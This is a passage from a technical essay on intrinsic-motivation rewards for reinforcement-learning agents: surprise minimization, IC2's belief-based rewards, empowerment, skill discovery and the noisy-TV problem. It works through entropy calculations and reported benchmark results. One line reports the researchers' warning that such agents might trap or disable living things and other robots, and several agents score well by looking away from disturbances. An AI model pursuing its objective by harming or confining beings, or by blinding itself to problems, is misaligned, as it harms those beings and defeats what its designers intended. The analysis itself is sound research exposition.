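There is also a more general reason why looking away can't help. If the agent's beliefs are correct, then over many runs, a room to which it gives a probability of 1/7 contains the cat a seventh of the time. Averaging the beliefs over runs and steps therefore gives the true visitation distribution of the hidden state, whatever the agent was looking at. An agent that minimizes the entropy of this average has the same objective as one that can see the whole house, and it can make progress only by changing what the cat does.

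### Avoiding the goat, tracking it or fencing it in

Rhinehart and colleagues imagine an agent outdoors, among trees, a goat and changing weather. What it has reason to do depends on which entropy it minimizes:

- Low observation entropy: the agent goes wherever the view varies least, and so avoids the goat.
- Low belief entropy: the agent finds the goat and keeps track of it. If the goat follows a predictable path, the agent has no reason to stop it.
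- Low latent visitation entropy: the agent has to know where the goat is and also keep it there. In their illustration, it loses sight of the goat while felling a tree, finds it again and fences it in. It then builds a house, inside which the weather hardly changes.

The relation between the last two entropies is exact. Let q_t be the agent's belief at step t, and q̄ the average of its beliefs over an episode. Then

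H(q̄) = average of H(q_t) + average of D(q_t ‖ q̄),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left-hand side is the latent visitation entropy. The first term on the right is the belief entropy, or how uncertain the agent is at a typical moment. The second measures how much its beliefs change during the episode. If the goat roams evenly over the field and the agent starts to follow it, the first term falls and the second rises by the same amount. The total falls only when the agent restricts where the goat can go.

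### How IC2 works

IC2 stands for Intrinsic Control via Information Capture. It has four parts.

The first is a latent state-space model, a neural network that learns its own description of the environment from camera images and actions. Rhinehart and colleagues explain in their appendix that the description consists of 16 variables with 16 possible values each. At every step, the model forecasts the next values from the previous ones and the agent's action, then corrects the forecast using the new image. The corrected forecast is the belief q_t. The model learns to reconstruct each image from its description, and training penalizes large corrections. This pushes the model to forecast things that are out of view, such as a box that is about to reappear.

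The second part is q̄, the equally weighted running average of the agent's beliefs so far in the episode. Like SMiRL's density model, it starts over in each episode, so the agent can stop an object wherever it finds it. An average over many episodes would also give the agent a reason to put the object in the same place every time.

The third part is an exploration policy, which only collects useful data for the model. It earns reward for reaching states where seven versions of the forecasting network disagree in their predictions. This disagreement estimates information gain about the model's parameters and leads the policy towards things the model predicts badly, which at first include every moving object.

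The fourth part is the control policy, which learns to maximize the reward under study. In each training round, the two policies collect 20 episodes each. The model learns from all 40, but the control policy learns only from its own 20, so exploration helps it only by improving the model. The control policy receives the current belief as input but not the running average or the time step, although both affect its reward. SMiRL's policy receives the equivalent information for this reason.

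### Four ways to reward a belief

The same model and running average allow several different rewards. With E for the average over the current belief q_t, and p_t for the model's forecast before the latest image, they are:

- niche creation: E[log q̄], which is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs;
- certainty: E[log q_t], the negative of belief entropy;
- state information gain: E[log q_t − log p_t], the amount by which the image improved on the forecast;
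- IC2: E[log q̄ − log q_t], which equals −D(q_t ‖ q̄).

Suppose an object can be on the left or the right. It may be frozen in a place the agent knows. It may be moving, jumping to a random side at each step while the agent watches. Or it may be lost, in which case the agent's belief stays at 50:50. Once the running average has settled, the rewards per step, in bits, are:

| Reward | Frozen | Moving and tracked | Lost |
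|---|---|---|---|
| Niche creation | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Certainty | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| State information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| IC2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Averaged over an episode, the niche-creation reward is the negative of latent visitation entropy, apart from the difference between a running average and a final one. It is the only reward in the table that ranks freezing the object above both alternatives. The certainty reward gives the agent no reason to do more than watch, and the information-gain reward favours watching because every jump gives the agent something new to learn. If the object switched sides on a regular schedule, the information gain would be 0, and the combined reward would favour freezing.

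The last row is odd because Rhinehart and colleagues describe their goal as minimizing latent visitation entropy, yet the IC2 reward is niche creation minus certainty. This reward penalizes changes in belief but not uncertainty, so the agent scores as well with a lost object as with a frozen one. Finding the object can even lower the reward. If the object has been lost for ten steps and the agent then finds and freezes it, the penalty is 0.87 bits on the first step and still 0.42 on the tenth. A niche-creation agent receives the same penalties, but its penalty was 1 bit per step while the object was lost, so finding the object improves its reward immediately. Rhinehart and colleagues subtract certainty deliberately, to encourage exploration and perhaps lead the agent to a broader niche.

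### Hiding, watching and freezing

The tests used four environments in which the agent sees only part of what is going on:

- TwoRoom is a grid of 5 by 5 cells with an empty room and a busy one, in which two colored dots move around. The agent sees the 3 by 3 cells around it and can "tag" a dot in view, which stops it for good. Episodes last 100 steps.
- The large TwoRoom has 15 by 15 cells and five dots, and the agent sees 5 by 5 cells.
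- In OneRoomCapture3D, a box bounces around a large three-dimensional room. The agent can freeze it when nearby or trap it against a wall.
- In Doom's DefendTheCenter map, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena while monsters approach. It can turn left, turn right or shoot, but not stand idle.

Rhinehart and colleagues trained each agent three times with different random seeds, for 5 million steps, and ran each trained policy 50 times. They compared the belief-based rewards with SMiRL applied to observations, with random actions and with an "oracle". In Doom the oracle was a policy trained on the game's own reward, and elsewhere it was a script with access to the true state. The averages were:

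| Agent | Dots locked, TwoRoom | Dots locked, large TwoRoom | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| State information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
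| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

IC2 came close to the oracle in the small TwoRoom and matched it in Doom, where the agent usually turned in one direction and shot the monsters as they came into view. It did less well in the large TwoRoom. It locked 58% of the dots there, but the entropy of their positions was 3.13, much closer to the 3.40 for random actions than to the oracle's 1.02, possibly because the agent needed much of the episode to find the dots.

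SMiRL often hid in the empty room of TwoRoom and left the dots moving. It had a dot in view 27% of the time, about the same as a random agent (28%), but it locked far fewer dots. The evidence that it hid therefore comes more from the low number of locked dots and the behaviour that Rhinehart and colleagues observed than from how often it saw the dots.

The information-gain agent watched without interfering, most clearly in two environments. In the small TwoRoom, it had dots in view 55% of the time and locked none of them. In Doom, it turned until a monster was close, then kept the monster centered on the screen by turning back and forth, and hardly ever fired. A monster's random movements are part of the hidden state, so each new image is informative and the agent keeps earning reward. In the other two environments, this agent locked or captured objects about as often as random actions did.

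Random actions did well because one action in six is a tag, and a tag is permanent. Even so, SMiRL, certainty and niche creation all did worse than random actions on all four measures. The niche-creation result matters most because that reward corresponds to latent visitation entropy. In the large TwoRoom, the niche-creation and certainty agents almost never saw a dot. In the three-dimensional room, the niche-creation agent saw the box 1% of the time, compared with 16% for random actions. In Doom, the niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then swung its view back and forth over the area it had cleared.

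So agents could still look away even when the reward depended on beliefs, most likely because the learned beliefs were wrong. The model computes the certainty reward, so if it is wrongly confident about things out of view, the agent gets the full reward for ignoring them. Under niche creation, tracking a moving object also earns no more reward than losing it, so the agent gains nothing from searching until it happens to try the tag action.

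Both successful rewards add a term to plain minimization, just as SMiRL needed a novelty bonus to find the safe room in HauntedHouse. IC2 adds a bonus for uncertain beliefs, and the combined reward adds information gain. It is still unclear why the IC2 agent looked for objects that its reward allows it to lose. One possibility is that its beliefs about them kept shifting, which IC2 penalizes. The model approximates each belief with five sampled guesses, too few to cover all the places where several dots could be, so the guesses would keep changing while the dots were out of view. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

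### The box that kept moving

The agent with the combined reward captured the box for more of the time than IC2 did, 84% against 73%, but it used a different method. IC2 usually walked up to the box and froze it. The other agent usually pinned the box against a wall without freezing it, so that the box bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. This counts as capture, but the box keeps moving a little. Measured by the entropy of the box's position, IC2 had more control, at −0.96 compared with −0.06. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.)

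Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the agent lets the box keep some movement because movement provides information. The two-position example supports this, since the combined reward is the same whether the agent watches the object jump randomly or freezes it. This indifference between watching and freezing may also explain why the agent killed no monsters in Doom. It had 1.16 monsters in view on average, the most of any agent, and behaved much like the agent rewarded for information gain alone.

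Pinning the box is also the only case in these tests where an agent restrained something without an action designed for that. The researchers supplied the tagging, freezing and shooting actions, each of which removes a disturbance with one command. No agent had to build anything like the goat's fence. The researchers still warned that such agents might trap or disable living things and other robots.

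### What the model does not represent

A belief-based reward gives the agent a reason to control something only if its model represents it. As Rhinehart and colleagues put it, Maxwell's demon would have no incentive to sort molecules if it didn't know they existed. This is why IC2 has a separate exploration policy, and why Rhinehart and colleagues expected better models to improve the method.

World models have since become much better, but they still have difficulty tracking hidden objects. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) presents FloWM, a model whose memory keeps updating the estimated positions of moving objects while they are out of view. It stores five copies of a map of the room, one for objects at rest and one for each of four directions of motion, and shifts each copy at the corresponding velocity.

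McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, tested FloWM in a room built with the same simulator as OneRoomCapture3D. Six blocks slid across the floor and bounced off the walls. After seeing 70 images, the model had to track the blocks for another 70 steps without any new images. For blocks out of view, a network trained to read FloWM's memory identified the exact cell 89% of the time. Accuracy dropped to about 4% when blocks moved diagonally or at double speed, which none of the five copies represents. Further training on such motion raised accuracy to 13% at most.

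The failure isn't specific to FloWM. McMillen and Yilmaz also built a simple tracker that stores a position and a velocity for each block, and gave it nearly exact positions for the blocks in view. It found 93% of the diagonal blocks but only 5% of the fast ones. When they added the higher speed to its list of allowed speeds, it found 94% of the fast ones.

How a model fails affects what a surprise minimizer does. If the model loses track of a block and its belief becomes spread out, niche creation penalizes the agent until it finds the block. If the model is instead confident that there is no block, the agent has no reason to look for one. McMillen and Yilmaz measured accuracy but not confidence, so their results don't distinguish these cases.

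*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) comes closer to doing so. Xie and Alanwar studied V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta that researchers also use for planning. They hid a moving ball from the part of the model that makes predictions, then checked whether its prediction for the hidden region was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. For the middle of the three model sizes, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first, but in none 0.27 seconds later. When the ball was at rest, the prediction stayed closer to the scene with the ball in between 13% and 41% of cases, depending on the size of the model.

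A simple readout of the features that V-JEPA 2 computes from video detected the ball every time, but the predictor didn't use those features to keep the ball in place. Xie and Alanwar partly repaired this. After 3,000 further training steps on artificial scenes of balls in boxes, the predictor kept a boxed ball in all cases, up from 5%. Training on ordinary video with different parts hidden kept a moving ball in the prediction for 1.1 seconds, but mostly as if it had stopped where it was last visible.

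An agent with such a predictor could stop a moving object from affecting its reward by turning away for a third of a second. This is an inference, because Xie and Alanwar didn't train an agent, and V-JEPA 2 produces a single prediction instead of the probabilities that IC2's rewards require. A prediction close to the empty scene may also reflect uncertainty about where the ball went.

*How to Explore with Belief* (2024) describes the opposite problem in entropy maximizers. An agent that maximizes the entropy of states sampled from its own beliefs can raise its score by staying uncertain, which makes its experience seem more varied than it is. The paper calls this hallucination and counters it by penalizing belief entropy. The problem can arise even when the agent's beliefs are perfectly correct, because the agent can stay uncertain by not looking. A minimizer gains nothing from ignorance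 unless its model is overconfident or its reward, like IC2's, does not penalize uncertainty.

### Beliefs in later agents

Recent work has studied parts of IC2 more than the whole. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares agents that plan with beliefs on a 5-by-5 grid. Food appears and disappears in two opposite corners, and an agent can tell whether a corner has food only by standing in it. One agent minimizes expected free energy, with no preference except to avoid running out of energy. When it acted with little randomness, it settled at one corner, where it could eat and be sure whether food was there. Another agent, which maximizes the variety of its future actions, kept travelling between the corners. At a setting where the two survived for similar lengths of time, the variety-maximizing agent made 13.3 trips per thousand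 steps and the free-energy agent made 3.8.

The free-energy agent stays close to the changing food supply and keeps checking it, much like someone tracking the goat. No action can make the supply steady, so the agent has no equivalent of fencing the goat in. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also gave their agents the exact rules of the grid, so the agents couldn't become falsely confident in a learned model.

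Furutanpey and Dustdar use a single reward to do what IC2 does with two policies. The reward equals information gain about the model's parameters minus a penalty for unpredictable transitions. The agent explores while it has something to learn about how the environment works, then prefers actions with predictable results. The reward omits information gain about the current state, and they tested it only on two small grids that the agent could see in full. Their experiments therefore don't test whether the agent would look away from a disturbance.

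The difference between surprising observations and uncertain beliefs may also help explain the failure that Han and colleagues reported with mice and a robot predator. Their simulated agent could see the predator only when it was in the agent's field of view. They penalized prediction error, which is large when the predator suddenly appears but can be small while it stays hidden. A penalty on belief entropy would apply whenever the predator's position was uncertain, which would give an agent a reason to wait and look, as the mice did. Han and colleagues didn't try such a penalty.

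## How does empowerment contain both drives?

The rewards in Rhinehart and colleagues' tests depend on what happens to the agent. Empowerment depends on what the agent could make happen, including outcomes it never chooses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actuators (the parts it acts with) through the environment to its own sensors. For a single action A and the state S′ that follows, this is

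empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing actions,

where I is mutual information, as in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. One way to split it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

H(S′) is the overall entropy of the outcomes. H(S′|A) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty left about the outcome once the action is known. An agent therefore has high empowerment if it can reach many outcomes and can predict which action leads to which. If outcomes are deterministic, the conditional entropy is 0, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*).

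### Which entropy goes down

It is tempting to read this formula as an entropy maximizer and a surprise minimizer joined together, with SMiRL supplying the part after the minus sign. But Berseth and colleagues state SMiRL's goal as minimizing the entropy of the agent's state distribution. That is an overall entropy, like H(S′), which empowerment maximizes. The entropy that empowerment keeps low is the conditional one. SMiRL and empowerment thus push the overall entropy in opposite directions. (The two overall entropies aren't identical, since SMiRL's covers an episode of actual behaviour and H(S′) covers one step of hypothetical choices.)

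Jarne Ornia and colleagues minimize an entropy rate that leaves out the agent's own randomness. This rate matches the subtracted term better, because it is the conditional entropy measured along the agent's actual path. However, their method has no counterpart to H(S′).

### Three rooms with four buttons

Suppose that three rooms each contain a panel with four buttons and a lamp that can show four colours.

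- In the controllable room, each button produces its own colour. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, the colours have an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the button leaves no uncertainty. Empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.
- In the noisy room, every button produces a random colour. The entropy is again 2 bits, but knowing the button doesn't help, so empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0.
- In the dead end, the lamp is red whatever the agent presses, so empowerment is 0 − 0 = 0.

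An entropy maximizer has no reason to prefer the controllable room to the noisy one, because it can get 2 bits of entropy in either. This is a simple case of the noisy-TV problem. A surprise minimizer is likewise indifferent between the controllable room and the dead end, because it can get 0 bits in both by pressing the same button repeatedly.

A fourth room shows that it isn't enough to combine the two tests and look for rooms where the agent can make the entropy either high or low. In this room, one button always produces red, and each of the other three produces a random colour.

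| Room | Highest entropy the agent can produce | Lowest entropy the agent can produce | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Noisy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One steady button, three random ones | 2 | 0 | 0.56 |

In the fourth room the agent can choose between order and disorder, but it can't choose blue. Its empowerment is less than the 1 bit that two options with no shared outcomes would give, because the random button can also turn the lamp red. The maximum of 0.56 bits requires pressing the steady button about 57% of the time.

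### A score for places

That 57% is part of a calculation, not a recommendation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls the maximizing behaviour "a device for scoring the state". Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining the agent's body without its controller and asking what that body could do. An agent driven by empowerment compares the scores of the states it can reach and moves to the highest-scoring one, where it doesn't have to use any of its options.

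Suppose that one room in the eight-room house is a hall and that every other room opens only onto it. An agent in the hall can stay or enter any of the other seven rooms, so its one-step empowerment is 3 bits. In the kitchen it can only stay or return to the hall, which gives 1 bit. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore goes to the hall and waits. Its visitation entropy is then 0, the same as that of a surprise minimizer that has settled in the kitchen. Empowerment thus combines the two drives in how the agent rates a place, but the agent's behaviour may show neither variety nor any effort to keep the world orderly. Salge and colleagues add that empowerment isn't designed to make an agent explore. If the agent knows little about its environment but already has high empowerment, it has no reason to learn more.

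Maximizing empowerment can still produce useful behaviour. Klyubin and colleagues studied a cart with a hinged pole on top, giving the controller no goal except empowerment, and Salge and colleagues list pole balancing among the problems that empowerment has solved. SMiRL's humanoid stayed upright because falling was unfamiliar, whereas an empowerment-maximizing agent keeps the pole upright because it can reach more outcomes from that position.

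The glued coin is the clearest example of the difference between empowerment and entropy reduction, because gluing removes all of the coin's entropy but leaves the agent with no empowerment over it. An agent that can leave the coin alone or turn it over has 1 bit of empowerment if it knows which side is up. If it doesn't know, either action leaves each side up half the time, so its empowerment is 0. With the sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, it has 0.531 bits. Klyubin and colleagues prove that, in general, knowing more about the situation before acting never lowers average empowerment. An agent that maximizes this average therefore has a reason to gather information before acting.

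### Skills as large actions

Researchers who train agents without a task have used the same split on a larger scale, replacing single actions with whole patterns of behaviour, or skills. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method, DIAYN. At the start of each episode the agent draws a skill number z at random, and the policy receives z along with the state. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The reward is

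r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the skill and q(z|s) is the discriminator's probability for it after seeing state s. The agent earns more by going to states that give away which skill it is following. On average, the reward is a lower bound on I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z). This is high if the skills together cover many states while each one keeps to a few.

Eysenbach and colleagues interpret this as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills. However, calculating empowerment involves varying how often the agent chooses each action while the actions' effects stay the same, whereas DIAYN fixes how often each skill is chosen and changes what the skills do. Eysenbach and colleagues fixed these frequencies because an earlier method that learned them soon used only a handful of skills.

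The number of skills limits the result. In the eight-room house, in bits:

| Skills | H(S) | Entropy within a skill | I(S; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, each staying in its own room | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two, each roaming over four rooms | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two, each staying in its own room | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two skills carry at most 1 bit of information, and they reach that limit whether the agent visits all eight rooms or only two. This is why *COLLIE* (2026), a newer skill-learning method, warns that maximizing the information alone may produce static behaviour. DIAYN adds a bonus for random actions, which favours roaming. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, in a grid world, dividing the cells evenly between two skills is optimal without the bonus and close to optimal with it.

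Without any task reward, DIAYN taught a simulated cheetah to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. But on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *CIC* that some of DIAYN's success came from the rule that ends an episode when the robot loses its balance. Under that rule, a constant reward of 1 per step worked better than DIAYN. When episodes had a fixed length, DIAYN earned almost no task reward. SMiRL's treadmill result was open to a similar doubt.

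DIAYN also has trouble getting started, which *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes as a chicken-and-egg problem. The discriminator can't distinguish skills until they differ, and the agent gets no reward for making them differ until the discriminator can distinguish them. DIAYN estimates the information as H(Z) − H(Z|S), which equals H(S) − H(S|Z) in theory but contains no direct reward for visiting new states.

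Laskin and colleagues' contrastive intrinsic control (CIC) therefore uses the split that starts with the entropy of behaviour, and aims for "diverse yet predictable behaviors". It estimates entropy from the distance between each change of state and its nearest neighbours among earlier ones. For predictability, it trains a contrastive network to match each change of state with the skill that produced it. The agents practised for 2 million steps without a task and then had 100,000 steps to learn one. Over 12 tasks with 10 runs each, CIC scored 79% higher than the next best skill-learning method and 18% higher than the next best method of any kind.

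But the version that worked best rewarded only entropy, not predictability. Its average score on eight of the tasks was 0.78, compared with 0.62 when the researchers also rewarded the agent for matching its skill. (A variant that rewarded the network's uncertainty scored 0.77, and each variant had only three runs per task, so the ranking at the top is unclear.) When entropy is the only reward, the contrastive network affects the agent only by shaping the features in which CIC measures distance, but it is still necessary, since learning on a standing task collapsed without it. The resulting agent maximizes entropy using features that distinguish behaviours well, and Laskin and colleagues report that most of its skills were rather chaotic.

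Later methods have moved further from an even balance. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes several that replace mutual information with a distance, so that skills must lead to states that are far apart and not merely distinguishable. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), agents discover useful movements in competitive games, and mutual information sorts these into skills that a person can select. In these systems, mutual information mainly makes behaviour selectable, and the variety comes from something else.

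### Is it all constrained entropy maximization?

Kiefer argues that empowerment belongs to a wider family of principles that maximize variety under a condition. Empowerment maximizes the variety of observations on the condition that actions control them. Active inference, the planning theory built on the free energy principle, maximizes the variety of states on the condition that the agent's observations fit its model. Kiefer argues that the maximum occupancy principle, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' proposal that agents seek to occupy as many future paths as possible, also has a condition, though a hidden one.

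The occupancy principle gives the agent, at each step,

αH(A|s) + βH(S′|s, a),

where the first entropy measures how varied its actions are in state s and the second how uncertain their results are. With a negative β, the agent seeks varied actions with predictable results. Kiefer treats this as an approximation to empowerment, while conceding that it departs from the spirit of the principle. The three rooms show how good the approximation is. If α is 1 and the agent presses the buttons at random, the scores per step are:

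| Room | Empowerment | Occupancy, β = 1 | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Noisy | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dead end | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A negative β solves the problem of the noisy room but not that of the dead end, where the agent earns 2 bits for pressing buttons that do nothing. Empowerment can also be written as H(A) − H(A|S′), and the occupancy score doesn't subtract the second term, which is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the next state is known. In the dead end, the red lamp doesn't reveal which button the agent pressed, so H(A|S′) is also 2 bits and empowerment is zero.

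Kiefer's own derivation has the same gap. At one point Kiefer writes the information between plans and observations as the entropy of the plans minus the entropy of the observations given the plan, which combines one term from each of two correct formulas. The result is right only if the observations have the same entropy as the plans. It gives the dead end 2 bits, as does the occupancy score with β = −1. Kiefer starts from this expression to rewrite empowerment as a kind of free energy, so that version has the same limitation.

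The link to active inference has a further problem, because expected free energy rewards only information gain about the current state when an agent has no preferences. In the controllable room, an agent that has decided which button to press gains no information from seeing the lamp, because it already knows the colour. In the noisy room, it gains 2 bits at every press. Information gain therefore ranks these rooms in the opposite order from empowerment. Kiefer connects information gain to empowerment by arguing that an agent effectively chooses states by choosing actions, but this is true only where the actions determine the states.

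Kiefer's argument about the hidden condition is stronger. Occupancy-seeking agents avoid death in simulations because the programmers model it as a state with no further actions and zero entropy. A real organism falls apart into a higher-entropy state when it dies, so Kiefer concludes that death ought to attract such an agent unless something distinguishes the agent from its surroundings. A defender could reply that the principle counts the agent's own actions and that a corpse takes none, but this would concede Kiefer's point, since someone has to decide what counts as an action. The same decision affects the dead end, which scores 2 bits if the four useless buttons count as four actions and 0 if they count as one.

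Kiefer also tries to reconcile maximizing entropy with minimizing surprise. In active inference, the agent plans with a fixed model and seeks variety only within what that model allows. This works for an agent with built-in preferences, but a SMiRL agent has none, so variety always works against its objective.

Each theory combines a preference for variety with some limit on it. Their conclusions about the three rooms differ because the limits differ, so even if we call them all constrained entropy maximization, most of the explanation lies in the constraints.

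### Why empowerment is hard to estimate

To calculate empowerment in a state, an agent needs to know how probable each outcome is after each action. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts by giving all actions the same probability. It then repeatedly shifts probability towards actions whose outcome probabilities differ most from the average across actions, until the result stops changing.

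Empowerment is easy to compute for one step. For longer plans, each sequence of actions counts as a separate action, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, almost 10 million of ten and about 30 billion of fifteen. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and extends the plans from where those end. Most calculations also assume that the agent commits to a sequence in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version in which each action can depend on what the agent has seen so far. Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than the value for sequences fixed in advance, but computing it means maximizing over every possible way of reacting.

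If an agent could set and measure a continuous quantity, such as position, with perfect precision, it could distinguish infinitely many outcomes, and its empowerment would be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) avoids this by adding noise to the sensor and limiting the strength of the actions. It also approximates the actions' effects as linear, which makes empowerment easy to compute. The resulting value depends on the assumed noise. When the noise is small compared with the effect of the actions, halving its spread adds about 1 bit for every dimension the agent can control.

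Even when empowerment is calculated exactly, it may give the agent no guidance. In the house where every room opens onto the hall, one-step empowerment is clearly highest in the hall. With two steps, the agent can reach all eight rooms from anywhere, so every room scores 3 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent powerful enough to reach everything sees no difference between places. In a maze of 100 cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable cells, but with a long enough horizon it would be 6.64 bits everywhere.

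The designer therefore has to choose both the horizon and what the agent senses. In another grid world, the agent could push a box. When it could sense the box's position, empowerment was highest near the box, because pushing it created additional outcomes. When it couldn't, empowerment was the same in every cell, even though the agent could still push the box.

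## What happens when the two drives compete or take turns?

An agent that maximizes empowerment may wait in the hall, so its behaviour need not be varied or orderly. Other researchers have tried to make an agent's actual behaviour both varied and orderly by training it to seek surprise at some times and avoid it at others.

Adding the two rewards doesn't achieve this. If −log p(s) has weight a and log p(s) has weight b, the total reward is

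−a log p(s) + b log p(s) = (a − b) × [−log p(s)].

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the agent is an ordinary entropy maximizer whose reward is 0.4 times its usual size, and this scaling doesn't change which policy is best. With the weights swapped, it is a surprise minimizer. With equal weights, its reward is zero whatever it does. Zhao and colleagues give this as their reason for seeking another way to combine the drives.

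The two terms don't cancel if each compares a state with a different set of experience. For example, Berseth and colleagues added a bonus to SMiRL for novelty relative to all of training. Two other methods instead maximize and minimize the same reward separately. Adversarial Surprise (2021) uses a different policy for each objective, and MOSS (Mixture of Surprises, 2022) uses a different set of skills for each.

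### A game between two policies

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, let two policies take turns driving one agent. Each round goes as follows:

1. The Explore policy acts for a fixed number of steps and leaves the agent in some state.
2. The Control policy takes over from there. It earns log p(o) for each observation o, where p is a density model of the episode's observations, as in SMiRL.
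3. Explore receives Control's total reward with the sign reversed, credited to the last step of Explore's own turn.

Each policy gains what the other loses. Explore gets no reward for its own surprise and can affect its reward only through the state in which it hands over to Control. It therefore gains little by spending its turn in front of a flashing light that Control can switch off or walk away from. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, Control flips a switch to stop the lights in the first room, and Explore then has to move on to the next room to find something that will surprise Control.

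Only the second half of Control's turn counts towards the reward, so Control can accept some surprise at first to reach a calmer state. SMiRL's reward discourages this. Both policies receive the density model's parameters and the time step, for the same reason that SMiRL's policy does. Each turn lasted 32 steps in the maze experiments, although turns of 8 to 16 steps worked best in a separate test. In the Atari games and Doom, Explore had 64 steps and Control had 128.

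### The pull of a noisy television

The game is partly an answer to the noisy-TV problem, the tendency of novelty-seeking agents to stay with random noise that they can never learn to predict. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish noise that is already present from noise that the agent's own actions trigger, as if it held the TV's remote control. *CIG* (2026) describes tests of the second kind, in which the agent fully controls when the picture changes but has no control over what appears.

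For an agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations, an identity determines how strong the pull is. Suppose that each observation can come from only one state, though one state can produce many observations. A room with a television then looks different at every step, but the agent always knows which room it is in. Let h(s) be the entropy of the observations in state s, which measures how noisy that state is. The probability of an observation o is the probability of its state times the probability of o in that state, so the surprise of o is the sum of two surprises:

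−log d(o) = −log d(s) − log p(o | s).

Averaging both sides over the agent's experience gives

H(O) = H(S) + Σ d(s) h(s).

Observation entropy is therefore state entropy plus the average observation noise. If different states can look alike, we must also subtract H(S|O), the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation. Zamboni and colleagues prove that in either case, state entropy is at least observation entropy minus the average noise.

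To find the policy that maximizes H(O), let Z = Σ 2^h(s) and d*(s) = 2^h(s)/Z, with h in bits. Then h(s) = log₂ Z + log₂ d*(s), and substituting this into the identity gives

H(O) = log₂ Z − D(d ‖ d*),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at its lowest, 0, only when d = d*. An agent that can divide its time as it likes therefore maximizes observation entropy by visiting each state in proportion to 2^h(s), or e^h(s) if h uses natural logarithms. Each extra bit of noise doubles the time the agent spends in a state relative to the others.

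Suppose that seven of the eight rooms in the house are quiet and always look the same, and that the eighth has a television. The agent's best policy depends on the television's noise as follows:

| Noise from the television (bits) | Share of time spent with it | State entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 22% | 2.95 |
| 3 | 53% | 2.31 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.08 |

Ten bits is very little noise. A screen of 25 black-and-white pixels that flicker independently produces 25 bits, and the agent would spend about one step in 4.8 million away from it. Maximizing the variety of its observations would therefore remove nearly all variety from its states. The same identity explains the dark room, because an agent that minimizes H(O) makes both terms as small as possible by staying in the quietest state.

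Noise also affects agents that seek prediction error. Hou and colleagues used a simulated car in a valley and added an action that freezes the car and replaces its observation with random numbers. They measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited, over five seeds. Adding the noisy action reduced coverage from 91% to 13% for an agent based on ICM and from 46% to 28% for one based on RND. Their own method rewards learning progress, the drop in prediction error since the last update of the agent's model. Its coverage fell only from 77% to 67%, because an agent makes no progress at predicting pure noise. Without the noisy action, however, four of the six other methods covered more.

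A noisy television doesn't always lower an agent's success rate much. In a test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent trying to reach a goal. The noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

Rewarding learning progress doesn't fix the entropy objective, because the formula for d* assumes no learning. An agent with a perfect model of the television would be drawn to it just as strongly. Zamboni and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for observations known to be unreliable. In their grid worlds, this helped when some observations were almost random and others almost exact, but not when all observations were noisy. The penalty also requires knowing how the agent's sensors work. Adversarial Surprise doesn't require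 this, because Control learns which states are predictable.

### What the game guarantees

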